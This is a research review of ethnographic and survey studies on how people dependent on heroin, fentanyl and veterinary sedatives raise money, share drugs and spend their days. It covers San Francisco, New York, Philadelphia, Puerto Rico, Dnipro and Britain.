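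The police made these livelihoods harder to maintain. During the first year of fieldwork, the city's Matrix Program began issuing tens of thousands of tickets for minor offences such as begging, loitering and drinking in public. Later in the 1990s Caltrans, the state transport department, bulldozed the camps and cut down the brush that hid them. Bourgois and Schonberg report that for the rest of the fieldwork the group could not keep a large camp going for more than a few weeks. Many users moved into abandoned or barely working vehicles. At one point the Highway Patrol forced Petey and his running partner Hank to move six times in three weeks.

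After evictions, the users had to find new places to sleep and replace lost blankets and syringes. Evictions also made it harder for them to earn money. In the six months after the Caltrans campaign, all the white users went to hospital with abscesses. Hank had been earning money by moving furniture, but an abscess and a back injury forced him to stop. He and Petey then depended entirely on Petey's begging. The police arrested Petey for begging, and he also lost a month's welfare payment because he had missed an appointment.

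Several local business owners paid Hank, Felix and Carter $20 each, enough for one bag of heroin, to cut down the last of the brush that gave the group's own camps cover. The men reasoned that someone else would do it if they refused.

### Sharing heroin as insurance

Bourgois and Schonberg write that a "moral economy of sharing" held the group together. The idea comes from the anthropologist Marcel Mauss, who studied how gifts create obligations in societies without markets. On Edgewater Boulevard the gifts were tastes of heroin, sips of wine and loans of small change, and most users could not have survived on the street without them.

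One evening Max, sweating and with his nose dripping, ran up to Frank and Felix just after they had injected. He had carried furniture all day but would not be paid until the job was finished the next day. Felix gave him the cotton they had filtered their heroin through, and Max squeezed out enough residue to hold off the worst of withdrawal until morning. The cotton was worth $2 at most. Frank and Felix were sleeping in Max's camp, so they owed him something, and they knew he would soon have money to return the favour.

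Users also traded skills. Sonny's veins were badly scarred, and one cold morning he woke Hank, who was good at injecting people in the neck. Hank had no money for his own first dose and was already showing signs of withdrawal. He injected Sonny and received the cotton in return.

Sharing works as a kind of insurance for people who find it hard to save. Suppose two users each fail to raise any money on one day in four, and their bad days are unrelated. Alone, each would go without heroin on those days. If they always share, they go without only when both fail, which happens one day in sixteen, though on many other days one man has to split what he bought. Sharing helps less when the same rainstorm or police sweep keeps both from raising money.

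It also excludes people who don't contribute. Frank and Felix injected in a filthy spot between two freeways, partly to avoid the police and partly to avoid Hogan, who had been complaining of withdrawal all day. Hogan had a reputation for being lazy and always broke, so he was unlikely to return a gift. A user's reputation affected whether others would help him when he was ill, so he had a reason to let them see him working.

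Users were also expected to repay past help when they had money. Carter explained that after a profitable theft he first had to look after the people who had looked after him, then live on what was left. "I got a debt every morning," he added, meaning withdrawal. Users who had to repay others and also faced withdrawal each morning could not stop hustling for long after one lucky day.

Researchers have found similar arrangements elsewhere. *Under the bridge in Tehran* describes homeless drug users there as living by "charity, hustling and sharing". *Navigating public, semi-public, and private drug use environments* reports that homeless users in Baltimore gained access to other people's houses and cars mainly by sharing drugs.

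None of this guaranteed a user's supply, since he had to keep earning and giving to stay in the arrangement, and his partners might cheat him. Hank spent one night in withdrawal, convinced that Petey had injected without him while he slept. Schonberg, sleeping in the next hammock, didn't see Petey inject, but in the morning he saw him hiding two syringes in his shirt.

### Days when nobody had to work

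Now and then users got heroin or morphine without effort. While Hank was in hospital, a nurse left a bag of his medication behind, and he told Petey to hide the morphine in the bathroom. Bourgois and Schonberg report that this let Petey stay at Hank's bedside for 48 hours without begging or moving furniture. Petey may also have wanted to be with Hank and out of the rain, but he could not have stayed so long if he had needed to go out for heroin.

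The other users expected a man with money to stop working. After a visitor to Hank's camp died, Carter said the visitor had been carrying more than $2,000. Another user, Tina, suspected Hank of taking it, and her evidence was that Petey had not worked for two whole days.

Hank once received a much larger windfall, an $8,000 inheritance. He bought a motor home, a motorcycle and ten grams of heroin, which would have lasted a pair using at Frank and Felix's rate about one or two weeks. He and Petey drove up and down the California coast until the money was gone. They had stopped worrying about the next bag, but they stayed active. Ben Q. in Harlem went back to selling marijuana the day after his windfall, so users evidently differed in what they did with a few days free from the search for heroin, though these cases don't show what they would have done with a year.

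### Outlaws and outcasts

In *Reinterpreting Ethnic Patterns among White and African American Men Who Inject Heroin*, Bourgois, Martinez and colleagues (2006) combined ten years of notes from Edgewater Boulevard with a much larger survey of drug injectors in San Francisco. They left out the women and the Latino users, partly because there were too few of them.

Most of the African American men on the boulevard saw themselves as successful outlaws. They lived mainly by petty crime and by small services such as washing windscreens at petrol stations, and considered passive begging demeaning. Some planned burglaries carefully, watching a site in advance or dressing as maintenance workers. They had regular buyers for stolen goods, and some businesses told them what to steal. They dressed well, often hid their homelessness, and kept in touch with their families.

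The white men tended to see themselves as outcasts whom heroin had defeated. They got most of their money from begging, but they also recycled, stole opportunistically and did odd jobs, often for less than the minimum wage. Most had lost contact with their families. They rarely went more than a few blocks from the boulevard, while the African American men travelled around the city to visit relatives, see the sights and look for things to steal. Many of the white men drank heavily and were asleep by sunset, while the African American men often stayed up all night smoking crack.

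To test this picture, the researchers used survey answers from 1,068 men who injected heroin daily, interviewed between 2000 and 2005. They compared African American and white men on 14 questions. The table gives the results for men aged 45 and over on the nine questions where the difference was statistically significant.

| Men aged 45 and over | African American | White |
|---|---|---|
| Called themselves homeless | 60% | 72% |
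| Had income from begging | 17% | 33% |
| Had sex with a woman in the past six months | 73% | 47% |
| Had been incarcerated | 71% | 57% |
| Median years in prison, among those who had served time | 10 | 7 |
| Median days of smoking crack in the past 30 | 10 | 4 |
| Had injected heroin and cocaine together | 53% | 41% |
| Had used methadone in the past year | 24% | 43% |
| Had an abscess in the past year | 44% | 54% |

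All nine differences fit the field notes. But two-thirds of the older white men reported no income from begging, so the white users on Edgewater Boulevard were not typical of white heroin injectors in the city. The two groups also did not differ significantly in whether they had income from jobs, crime, social services, or family and friends, although the fieldwork had suggested they would differ. Bourgois and colleagues think men may have forgotten some income or been unwilling to admit to crimes in a formal interview. It is also possible that most African American and white users earned their money in fairly similar ways, and that the contrast was sharper in this one small network. The researchers warn that the findings could encourage stereotypes.

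Ricky Bluthenthal, who studies drug use and health, recalls in McDonald (2022), *What Ethnographers Have Learned from People Who Use Drugs*, that sceptics often dismiss ethnography because its samples are small and not random. In this case, researchers could use the survey to see which findings held outside the group. The survey was also biased, because it drew people who were free in the daytime and wanted a payment of $15 to $20. It probably missed some of the busiest and the most prosperous users.

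### Why users of the same drug lived differently

Both groups on the boulevard needed heroin several times a day. Dependence explains why each man had to get heroin, but not why one group planned burglaries while the other stood by the road with signs.

The African American users could not have lived by passive begging as easily as the white users did. Bourgois and Schonberg observed that the police enforced the laws on begging and loitering more strictly against them, and that even the oldest and frailest seemed to frighten passers-by who gave money to white beggars. The African American users themselves gave different reasons, saying that begging was boring or not in their character.

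The men's earlier lives also differed. All the African American men had been locked up as teenagers for gang fighting, before they used heroin, and younger people on the street respected them as veterans. These men, whose families had come from the rural South, compared the white users' dealings with employers to slavery. As boys, many of the white men had worked for their fathers' small businesses, and they found it easier to accept a boss's favours.

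Other drugs probably account for part of the contrast. Crack is a stimulant, so it would keep a man awake, and it would also give him another drug to pay for. Alcohol sends people to sleep, and methadone makes the next dose of heroin less urgent.

The difference in energy may also have been larger than the difference in hours. Carter remarked that he went out to steal in the morning and came back after dark to find Petey still begging in the same place. Both men had been out all day, but their work required different amounts of planning and movement, and they felt differently about it.

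The African American men, who were the more enterprising group, also claimed to enjoy heroin more. They would search for a usable vein for 20 minutes or longer to get the initial rush of pleasure, while many of the white men injected into fat or muscle and said they took heroin only to avoid being ill. This is the opposite of what we would expect if contentment made users idle, as Kolb had believed.

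### Poverty, policing and choice

Bourgois and Schonberg argue that people usually blame users' characters for conditions that a changing economy and harsh policing have imposed. They borrow the word "lumpen" from Karl Marx, who used it contemptuously for people with no place in the productive economy. They use it without contempt in the term "lumpen abuse", which describes how suffering imposed from above, through lost jobs or police raids, also makes people harm themselves and one another.

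Carter's job at the Christmas tree lot illustrates the argument and its difficulties. He once stayed away for about five hours and pretended to have taken a short break. The owner fired him, then took him back on condition that he work at the rear of the lot, where he earned no tips. Carter told Bourgois that stealing gave him a rush and the job bored him, but also that nobody could drag him away from a job with a dental plan. He gave Schonberg $60 to save for a methadone programme, so that he would no longer have to leave work to inject. The programme had a month-long waiting list, and by the time he was eligible, the job had ended with the Christmas season.

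The waiting list and the short season were beyond Carter's control, but the five-hour break was at least partly his own doing. An account that stresses outside forces can obscure this. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Homeless addicts fragile lives* (2009), a review of the book, describes the users as "unable to exit" the cycle of poverty, violence and drug use, which makes it hard to explain Carter's attempt to get out. The users sometimes joked that nobody had put a gun to their heads and made them inject heroin.

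Bourgois and Schonberg anticipate the objection. They think neither outside forces nor individual will alone can explain what people do, and they describe users' decisions and betrayals in detail. This is reasonable, but it makes their theory hard to test, because they can trace a user's behaviour to the same forces whether he works hard or gives up. Their comparison of the two groups is more informative because it identifies particular differences, such as how passers-by treated beggars, that other researchers could look for elsewhere.

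Praising users' resourcefulness carries a different risk, which is that it can obscure their suffering. *Righteous Dopefiend* calls them "amazingly effective hustlers" and reasons that they could not have survived on the street otherwise. But some didn't survive, including Scotty, Petey's first running partner, who died of an overdose at 36, weighing 115 pounds. Max said there was "nothing enjoyable about this life".

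Petey never stopped working for long, even when he was vomiting blood and could hardly stand. Schonberg offered to drive him to the hospital, but Petey wanted to wait until the following week, when a research project was going to pay him $15 to collect the results of a hepatitis test. About two weeks later he was unconscious in his hammock. He weighed 94 pounds in intensive care.

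## Recent fieldwork: Puerto Rico, Ukraine and the fentanyl market

Most fieldwork on busy users comes from large American cities, and nearly all of it is about heroin. Studies from other places suggest that users still hustle when they have no other income, but those with steady money can have quiet days. In much of North America, sellers have replaced heroin with fentanyl, a synthetic opioid 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine, and often mix it with sedatives made for animals. Fentanyl can be much cheaper than heroin, but it wears off sooner, and the added sedatives leave many users unconscious for part of the day.

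### Odd jobs in rural Puerto Rico

*It gives you nothing but it takes away everything* (Abadie, Syron and colleagues, 2018) describes people in rural Puerto Rico who injected heroin and cocaine. During a two-year study, fieldworkers accompanied participants as they raised money, bought drugs and injected them. Of the participants, 87% were unemployed, and half injected four or more times a day. They needed $11 to $100 or more a day, depending on how often they injected.

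They raised the money by begging outside pharmacies, bakeries and banks, washing cars, carrying shoppers' groceries and watching over parking lots. This is closer to how the white users on Edgewater Boulevard got by than to the burglaries in Harlem. Theft is missing from the list, perhaps because people were less willing to steal with a fieldworker beside them.

The researchers also gave 18 participants disposable cameras and asked them to photograph things they liked to do, things that made them happy or sad, and things they needed for injecting. Many photographed their homes, where they enjoyed the high while cleaning, gardening, watching television or playing with their pets. The exercise favoured scenes at home, because the researchers had told participants not to photograph anything risky and most of those with cameras had somewhere to live. Still, a fieldworker who met them only outside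 the supermarket would have missed this part of their day.

### What made a day predictable in Dnipro

In 2018, before the full-scale war, Owczarzak, Chien and colleagues interviewed 30 people who injected drugs in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro for *A qualitative exploration of daily path and daily routine* (2022). Each person described a typical day, marked on a printed map where they went, and estimated when they arrived and left. All of them had housing, and about a third had formal jobs.

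Twelve people had unpredictable routines, nine had predictable ones and nine were in between. The groups differed mainly in whether people had a steady income, a regular source of drugs and the same companions from day to day. People with predictable routines tended to have all three, and people with unpredictable routines tended to have none.

Myron, a 40-year-old man, looked for day labour on building sites. When there was none, he searched dumps and abandoned buildings for scrap metal, and often ran into other users doing the same. They would pool their scrap, send one person to sell it, and buy drugs at once. He had about ten such acquaintances, so in the morning he could hardly know where or with whom he would inject.

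Tetiana, 42, had predictable days with little in them. Employers turned her down because of her criminal record, but she had money from her boyfriend and child benefits, and she bought from a dealer she had known at school. After her morning injection she cleaned the flat and spent the day on the internet. She called this a "drab existence", and she sounds more bored than contented. Street fieldworkers tend to miss users like her.

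Other people with regular habits worked hard. Viktor, who said his days did not differ at all, earned his only income by arranging drug purchases for others. Sergiy, in the middle group, worked full time in a plastics factory and took drugs three or four times a day, sometimes in the locker room with colleagues. Ivan, also in the middle group, spent most days picking pockets with the same friend, though they travelled all over the city to do it. The three groups therefore differ in how much their days varied, which is a poor guide to how busy they were.

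Steady money probably matters most, since someone who has it can plan when to buy and from whom. A study of this design can't establish this, because a reliable dealer may also help a person keep a job. The maps also showed that users' accounts of themselves can be unreliable, since some people said their activities took them "all over the city" and then drew a day confined to one district.

Users in Cologne seem to have hustled much less. *Characteristics, crack use, housing situation and psychosocial problems* (2025) reports a survey of 119 people in the city's open drug scene, where heroin was still the main drug and most heroin users took it daily. Only 15 people reported income from dealing, 11 from begging and six from stealing. With burglary, collecting bottles, selling newspapers and help from family included, there were 48 answers, so at least 71 people named none of these sources.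 Some probably kept quiet about crimes. But most who answered a separate income question were unemployed, and German benefits may have spared them much of the daily search for cash.

Without such support, lack of money can limit how much people use. In Uganda, *Take services to the people* (2024) found that lack of funds was the main thing keeping people from injecting more often. A 20-year-old woman said that even while she was injecting heroin, she was thinking about how to pay for the next dose.

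### Working before withdrawal begins

By 2022 fentanyl had largely replaced heroin in New York. Frank, Elliott and colleagues (2023), in *As safe as possible*, interviewed 32 people there who used illegal opioids and had been through withdrawal in the previous month. Frank told them that he had used illegal opioids himself and was taking methadone, which probably made them more candid. The study required recent withdrawal, so it excluded anyone whose supply was reliable enough to prevent it.

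Participants described a near-constant effort to stay ahead of withdrawal, which they said was more frequent and more severe with fentanyl than with heroin. One woman expected it six to ten hours after using, and a man said he felt sick every couple of hours.

The users knew that in withdrawal they took risks such as sharing syringes, stealing from relatives or buying from strangers, so they tried to get money and drugs before they became ill. Shauna, 48, went out to earn early because she did not have the energy once she was in withdrawal. Andrew, 30, preferred to shoplift while he was well, since a thief who needs the money too badly will go ahead even when staff are watching. He stole in advance if he thought his dealer would be unavailable the next day.

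Buying drugs early was therefore a way to avoid danger. This gives users a reason to hustle even when they feel fine, which an observer might mistake for a love of hustling. Frank and colleagues argue that such planning is rational, and that it counts against theories that treat risk-taking as a symptom of a diseased brain. But participants generally agreed that nobody could keep withdrawal away for good, especially with fentanyl.

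Money and friends made a large difference. Lawrence, who had a job while using heroin, said he very rarely had to take risks. Others had friends who gave them drugs or dealers who supplied them on credit. Isaiah, at 55, tried selling fentanyl but kept using his own stock, much like Preble and Casey's juggler, and found that stealing worked better.

### Cheap fentanyl in San Francisco

Opioid prices fell sharply in some places. Ciccarone, Holm and colleagues (2024) report in *Innovation and adaptation* that a gram of street fentanyl usually cost about $10 in San Francisco in 2022. They interviewed 34 people recruited through syringe programmes, watched people use drugs, and filmed 12 smoking sessions. Most participants now smoked fentanyl, often because years of injecting had ruined their veins.

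One man made a gram last three or four days, which at $10 a gram would cost him about $3 a day. Another used a gram a day, and a few used two or three. Even three grams would cost $30, about the least that each of the running partners on Edgewater Boulevard had needed for heroin years earlier. Someone who makes $5 an hour can pay for a gram in two hours but would need eight to pay for $40 worth of heroin. The comparison is rough because the strength of a gram varied widely and a stronger product cost $20 to $50.

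Short relief makes fentanyl users dose more often, while low prices reduce the hustling each dose requires. Several participants smoked at least hourly, and *Multilevel drivers and constraints of shifts from injecting to smoking opioids* (2026) quotes a user in San Diego who smoked "all day…like every hour". But one gram may be enough for someone who smokes sixteen times a day, so fentanyl can increase the number of doses without a matching increase in purchases or hours of hustling.

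Users seem to have spent some of the time they saved on more smoking. One man said he would "smoke just to smoke" when he was bored, and another participant called it more of a pastime than a treatment for pain. Another man, who smoked every hour, said he wouldn't have gone into physical withdrawal until the end of the day, so withdrawal can't have been the reason for most of his doses. These people sound less active than Preble and Casey's hustlers, which suggests that the cost of the drug was the reason for much of the hustling. But the interviewers were studying how people smoked and didn't record how long participants spent making money.

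People who used cheap fentanyl still had little money. In the San Diego study, which also covered Tijuana, 72% of the 36 participants earned less than $500 a month. Heroin users in Detroit had spent $500 on heroin in about ten days.

### Xylazine and the hours lost to sedation

Xylazine is a veterinary sedative not approved for use in people. It is not an opioid, so naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, does not counteract it. *Prevalence of Illicit Drug Detection in 5 US Cities* (2026) reports tests of 444 people who injected drugs, which found fentanyl in 93% and xylazine in 53%. Xylazine was most common in Philadelphia, where laboratories had found it in 99% of fentanyl samples in the first half of 2023.

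In early 2024, Reed, Martín González and colleagues (2025, *Anything can happen*) interviewed 40 people they had approached on the street in Kensington, a Philadelphia neighbourhood with a large drug market. Of these, 34 said they were regularly so deeply sedated that they woke to find belongings missing, and 22 reported being sedated while walking. Some came round in traffic or in a different part of the city, and one man had fallen onto the railway tracks and broken his ribs.

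Jawa, Shang and colleagues (2026) found the same stupor in Massachusetts. For *Navigating an Unpredictable Supply*, they surveyed 171 clients of syringe programmes in August 2023, all of whom had recently had drug-related wounds. Among the 136 who believed they had taken xylazine, 77% reported sedation and 52% loss of consciousness. One described "standing sleeping for an hour". Jawa and colleagues reject the idea that users are passive, but their evidence covers how people try to protect their health, for instance by asking someone to watch over them, and not whether they spent the day hustling.

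For some users, withdrawal also came sooner. Kendall, a 43-year-old woman in Kensington, said fentanyl used to hold off withdrawal for about six hours, but with xylazine she was ill again about every two hours. Eight other participants described a faster onset of withdrawal. Reed and colleagues note that this conflicts with earlier reports that xylazine prolongs the effects of fentanyl, so two hours may be unusually short.

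If Kendall's estimate is right, users have far less time when they are both awake and free of withdrawal. Suppose a dose of heroin makes someone drowsy for one hour and prevents withdrawal for eight. In a 16-hour day he needs two doses and has 14 hours in which he can work. If a dose of fentanyl and xylazine sedates him for one hour and prevents withdrawal for only two, he needs eight doses and is sedated for eight hours. The other eight hours come one at a time, between doses. An hour is enough to beg or shoplift, but very little time for a planned burglary or a day's labouring.

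Buying all eight doses at once would take less time than making eight separate purchases, but he might wake up to find them gone. One man in Kensington no longer took money, jewellery or a phone onto the street because he expected to lose them. The police are another reason not to carry a supply. A woman in Frank and colleagues' study used her heroin as soon as she bought it, partly so that officers would find nothing on her.

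### Staying awake to hustle

Some users took stimulants to get through the day. For *Tranq burn* (2025), Ciccarone, Karandinos and colleagues interviewed 30 people in Philadelphia in October 2023. Chris, 23, said that almost everyone there now used crack, cocaine or methamphetamine as well, partly to avoid robbery and partly "so you can do what you got to do". He said that xylazine "just wipes you out". In Reed and colleagues' study, nine people used stimulants, or took more of them, to counter the sedation.

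A stimulant keeps a user awake longer, but he then has a second drug to pay for. *Severe bacterial infections in people who inject drugs* (2022) reports that fentanyl, especially together with stimulants, led people to inject more often, in many cases over 15 times a day. One patient said people who began taking cocaine to stay awake ended up with "two addictions".

Injecting alone could take up much of the day. Users in Philadelphia said their veins failed within weeks or months of starting on xylazine, and the researchers watched people make many attempts before finding a vein. If each injection took 20 minutes, 15 a day would take five hours. Such a user is busy, but not in the way Preble and Casey meant.

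Heavy sedation also makes ordinary work harder. Hill, Minahan-Rowley and colleagues (2026), in *Zeroing in on xylazine*, surveyed 114 people in Connecticut in 2024 and interviewed 31 of them. After allowing for fentanyl use and contact with support services, unemployed people had about 6.5 times the odds of reporting xylazine use that everyone else had. Many interviewees said sedation made it hard to drive to work or stay awake there. The survey can't show whether xylazine caused people to lose their jobs, because unemployed people may have been more exposed to it.

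Jamila, one of the Connecticut users, compared the heavy sedation from xylazine to barely being able to keep her eyes open on the motorway. Yet she had not seen a doctor for over a year because she was "too busy ripping and running".

In Kensington, only four of the 40 participants described having to concentrate on making money or being unable to do much except hustle. The interviewers were asking about xylazine, so others may have hustled without mentioning it. But none of the older studies describes a group like this one, in which 85% regularly woke to find they had been robbed. The 85% figure may be high because the researchers recruited on the street and 40% of the participants had no housing. On the other hand, they excluded people too intoxicated to consent, who may have been among the most sedated.

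Some of these people liked being unconscious. Ten of the 40 said they enjoyed xylazine and mentioned no drawbacks, and one man valued it because it "washes away time". His view is close to the old idea of heroin as an escape from life. Seventeen disliked xylazine altogether. Many took it because sellers had mixed it into the fentanyl and users had become dependent on both, so their stupor is poor evidence that they had given up on other goals.

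### Medetomidine

In late 2024 medetomidine, another veterinary sedative, replaced xylazine as the most common adulterant in Philadelphia's illegal opioids, according to Huo, London and colleagues in *Notes from the Field* (2025). *Responding to medetomidine in Philadelphia* (2026) reports that the share of the city's fentanyl samples containing it rose from 29% in May to 87% in November. Emergency visits for severe opioid withdrawal more than doubled by the end of the year.

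Medetomidine causes prolonged sedation, and doctors linked it to the worsening withdrawal. Users may lose working hours both after a dose and when they cannot get one. But these reports come from laboratories and from hospitals, which treat users at their worst. They don't describe how people taking medetomidine raise money or spend an ordinary day.

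## What the studies share, where they differ and whom they missed

Researchers in New York, Detroit, San Francisco and Dnipro all met dependent users who spent much of the day raising money and buying drugs. The researchers disagree about how hard these users worked and how they felt about it. Some of the disagreement comes from real differences between places and decades, and some from the rules for choosing whom to study.

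| Place and period | Sample | Who could get into it | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1960s (Preble and Casey) | About 150 | Hospital patients and people in similar neighbourhoods | Virtually all committed crimes to pay for heroin |
| San Francisco Bay, from 1977 (Rosenbaum and Murphy) | 100 women | Women reached by introductions and public notices, plus a few in jail or treatment | The search for heroin crowded out jobs and children |
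| Harlem, 1978–82 (Johnson and colleagues) | 201 | Street users who routinely committed crimes | Daily users got cash from crime on half their days |
| Four US cities, published 1985 (Hanson and colleagues) | 124 men | Black men in the inner city who used regularly | Orderly days, spent mostly on money and contacts |
| San Francisco, 1994–2006 (Bourgois and Schonberg) | About 20 | One network of mostly homeless users | Constant hustling, with gifts of heroin on bad days |
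| Detroit, 2006–08 (Draus, Roddy and Greenwald) | 109 | Mostly men, without regular legal jobs | Steady routines for making money |
| Dnipro, 2018 (Owczarzak and colleagues) | 30 | People with housing who injected drugs | Anything from a factory job to a day on the internet |
| Philadelphia, 2024 (Reed and colleagues) | 40 | People approached on the street | Heavy sedation and little mention of hustling |

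Recruitment explains some of the contrast between Harlem's busy sample and the quiet days of some people in Dnipro. But it can't explain every difference in the table, since the Philadelphia researchers also recruited people on the street and heard mostly about sedation.

Researchers have attributed the hustle to withdrawal, the price of heroin, poverty and the status that a good hustler enjoys. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of who is busy and when.

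### Fear of withdrawal

If users hustled only to avoid withdrawal, they would stop once they had enough for the next dose, and people who faced no withdrawal would not hustle at all. The New Yorkers on fentanyl who went out to earn before they fell ill fit this well, and so does Petey, who stayed at Hank's bedside for two days once he had morphine. The irregular users in Harlem do not fit, because many of them had methadone and still stole.

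The magazine Reason (2003) argued that popular accounts greatly exaggerate withdrawal, which it compared to flu. Users often go through withdrawal on purpose to make their habit cheaper, as some of Preble and Casey's hospital patients did. Many also return to heroin long after withdrawal has ended.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who chooses to go through withdrawal can pick a week when he has a bed and nothing to do, and he may still dread withdrawal when he is on the street with no money. A return to heroin after six months off it shows that something besides withdrawal attracts the user, but it doesn't show why a dependent user goes out to look for heroin each morning.

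### How often long-term users still got high

Lindesmith, who had interviewed users in Chicago, made withdrawal central to his theory, which is one of 43 accounts of drug use collected in *Theories on Drug Abuse* (Lettieri, Sayers and Pearson, 1980). He thought that craving develops only after a dependent person has knowingly used a dose to end withdrawal. He knew someone who had taken heroin on and off for about 40 years without becoming addicted, and thought this fitted his theory because the doses were too far apart to produce withdrawal.

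William McAuliffe and Robert Gordon challenged Lindesmith in *A test of Lindesmith's theory of addiction* (1974), a study of how often long-term users still felt euphoria. They concluded that euphoria remained one of the main rewards of heroin even in chronic addiction. It should have been rare or unimportant if relief from withdrawal was all that kept these people using. In their later summary for Lettieri and colleagues, they describe a few users who almost never felt euphoria and a few who got high on nearly every injection. Most street users were in between, avoiding withdrawal and getting high some of the time.

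A user who was ill and had only a small amount of heroin settled for feeling well. With more, he took enough to get high as well, and often injected again soon afterwards purely for pleasure. McAuliffe and Gordon thought that withdrawal sets the lowest rate at which a dependent person can go on using.

Suppose $20 of heroin prevents a user's withdrawal for a day and $40 also gets him high. A user who cares only about avoiding withdrawal can go home once he has $20, while one who wants to get high has a reason to stay out. On a bad day both may come home with $20, so a fieldworker could not tell them apart. This may help explain why Harlem's daily users took such different amounts from one day to the next.

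McAuliffe and Gordon also interviewed people who had used opiates daily for many months without stopping long enough to feel withdrawal. These people can't have learned to want the drug by using it to relieve withdrawal. However, the evidence on euphoria comes from users' own reports, and people differ in what they call a high.

The two men's comparison with doctors is less convincing. Doctors who took opiates typically did not seek euphoria, kept their doses moderate and rarely turned to crime. *The Role of Euphoric Effects in the Opiate Addictions of Heroin Addicts*, a later paper, likewise describes euphoria-seeking as one of the main causes of crime and unemployment in people who started opiates for non-medical reasons. But a doctor has a salary and access to drugs at work, so he would have little need to steal even if he loved getting high.

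### High prices under prohibition

If the price of illegal heroin drove the hustle, users should have been busier when heroin was expensive than when it was cheap or free. This fits New York in the 1950s and 1960s, where theft rose with the price. It also fits the Kentucky users who got their drugs legally, though most of them were working, so a cheap supply ended their need to hustle without making them idle. Maintenance treatment, in which a clinic provides an opioid every day, is the obvious place to look for the same effect.

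Prohibition also takes up users' time. *Measuring Heroin Availability* (Rocheleau and Kleiman, 1993) includes in a drug's "effective price" the risk of arrest or robbery, doubts about quality, the danger of overdose and the time it takes to find a seller. A user may therefore have a long day even when heroin itself is fairly cheap.

Heroin became cheaper in the United States. By Rocheleau and Kleiman's figures, the price of a pure milligram fell from an average of $2.00 in 1979–88 to about $0.90 in 1992. Users who kept taking the same amount would have needed less than half as much money. But Boyum and Rocheleau (1994), in *Heroin Users in New York, Chicago, and San Diego*, found habits so large that they thought estimates of national consumption should be two or three times higher. The price drop meant that $36 bought 40 milligrams of pure heroin instead of 18. Users may have responded by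 taking more heroin rather than working less, though nobody followed the same people through the change.

Price also can't explain why people in the same market, such as the two groups of men on Edgewater Boulevard, hustled so differently.

### Poverty and the lack of jobs

If poverty explained the hustle, poor people who did not use heroin should live much the same way, and users with other income should hustle less. Boyum and Rocheleau's interviews with 150 users, 50 each in Chicago, New York and San Diego, give some support to the idea that other income matters. Asked for their largest source of income, 29% named public assistance, 29% crime other than drug dealing, 13% legal work, 11% dealing and 10% prostitution. Median income in the past month was $522.50 from legal sources and $500 from illegal ones. In San Diego, where legal incomes were highest, 32% named a legal activity such as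 a job, begging or a loan as their main source, compared with 18% in New York and 12% in Chicago.

These users got some money from welfare, which takes much less effort each day than stealing. But a legal income of $522.50 a month comes to about $17 a day, before food and rent, and only 17% of the sample had no illegal income that month. Boyum and Rocheleau suspected that many would commit more crimes without the benefits.

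Helmer and Vietorisz argued most strongly that the job market explains heroin use. They treated taking up heroin as a way into the heroin trade. Teenage unemployment peaked in 1949–50 and again in 1971–72, close to two waves of heroin use, but they called their evidence "still far from decisive". The second wave may have come too early to fit their argument, since Boyum and Rocheleau's users most often first took heroin in 1968, 1969 or 1970, before unemployment peaked. However, a sample of 150 people who were still using in 1994 isn't enough to date a national epidemic conclusively.

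Helmer and Vietorisz also complained that researchers almost never compared heroin users with other people of the same class, and so mistook ordinary working-class life for a result of addiction. This criticism applies to much of the street fieldwork, though poverty alone can't explain the difference between Harlem's daily and irregular users.

### The status and meaning of the hustle

If users valued the hustle for itself, they should sometimes keep hustling when they don't need the money, or choose a harder way of getting money over an easier one. Ben Q. went back to selling marijuana the day after his windfall. The African American men on Edgewater Boulevard preferred burglary to begging, though begging would also have been harder for them than for the white men.

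Stephens took this idea furthest in *The Street Addict Role*, where the role is a "blueprint for living" for many users. The Office of Technology Assessment quotes an ethnographer of the early 1970s who thought heroin and hustling served many users "in the same way that jobs, sex, and consumption serve nonaddicts". He had often wondered whether users' contempt for work was sour grapes, since few had ever had a worthwhile job. He decided it went deeper, because most had probably felt this way before they became dependent.

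That makes status hard to separate from poverty. A man with little education may hold on to his reputation as a dealer because no other role open to him would bring as much respect or money. He would appear to love the hustle, but he might give it up for a decent job.

It is also hard to separate from dependence. In Johnson's contribution to Lettieri and colleagues, people who inject heroin share norms that require them to seek it constantly, inject at least daily and spend most of what they have on it. A user who did not care about these norms but went into withdrawal every eight hours would behave in much the same way. Johnson also notes that many injectors have days without heroin, so even committed users fall short of the norm of daily injection.

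The idea that users enjoyed the hustle fits several groups poorly. Women in San Francisco were relieved when methadone freed them from it, and Max, on Edgewater Boulevard, enjoyed nothing about the life. Withdrawal and the price of heroin probably explain more of the daily effort than status does, since a man who will be ill by noon and needs $20 has to go out whether or not he admires hustlers. Status seems to matter more when users choose between hustles and on days when they need money less urgently.

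### People with jobs

Street researchers say the least about users who did not need to hustle. The Office of Technology Assessment gave several reasons besides fieldworkers' taste for adventure, including that some ethnographers considered research on drug and criminal subcultures more professionally rewarding and that some funders saw drugs as a problem of poor minority communities. As a result, the agency wrote in 1994, "virtually nothing" was known about controlled users or about long-term users outside drug subcultures.

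Many users with jobs belong to one of these groups. *Social Behavior Public Policy and Nonharmful Drug Use* reports that, of the 555 New Yorkers who had held full-time jobs while dependent, 70% had kept one for at least a year and 71% had taken heroin at work. Most thought that drugs made the job easier. A fieldworker on a street corner at ten in the morning would not have met those who were at work.

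In a study Kolb published in 1928, three-quarters of the 119 opiate users he interviewed had good work records, even though he thought that contented users tended to become idlers. One of those with good records was a 66-year-old woman who had taken large amounts of morphine every day for 37 years and supported herself by physical labour.

### Controlled use in Britain

In 2004 and 2005 Hamish Warburton, Paul Turnbull and Mike Hough interviewed 51 people in Britain about occasional and controlled heroin use. Almost all had jobs or were studying, and they had more money and better housing than the people in most heroin research. Some had never been dependent, some had gone from dependent to occasional use, and others had been dependent for years but limited how much they took.

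Most of the 51 avoided using heroin with people deeply involved in the heroin scene or in crime, who were the people most likely to introduce them to a street ethnographer.

McSweeney and Turnbull, in *Exploring user perceptions of occasional and controlled heroin use*, interviewed 32 of their 51 participants again to see whether their control over heroin use had lasted. Fourteen had stopped using heroin, seven had cut down, five had not changed and six were using it more often. Of the 21 who had stopped or cut down, 12 had done so without treatment. Some said they had grown tired of the routine of getting heroin, so getting it had taken effort for them too. The 19 who were not interviewed again may have been doing worse, or may have moved.

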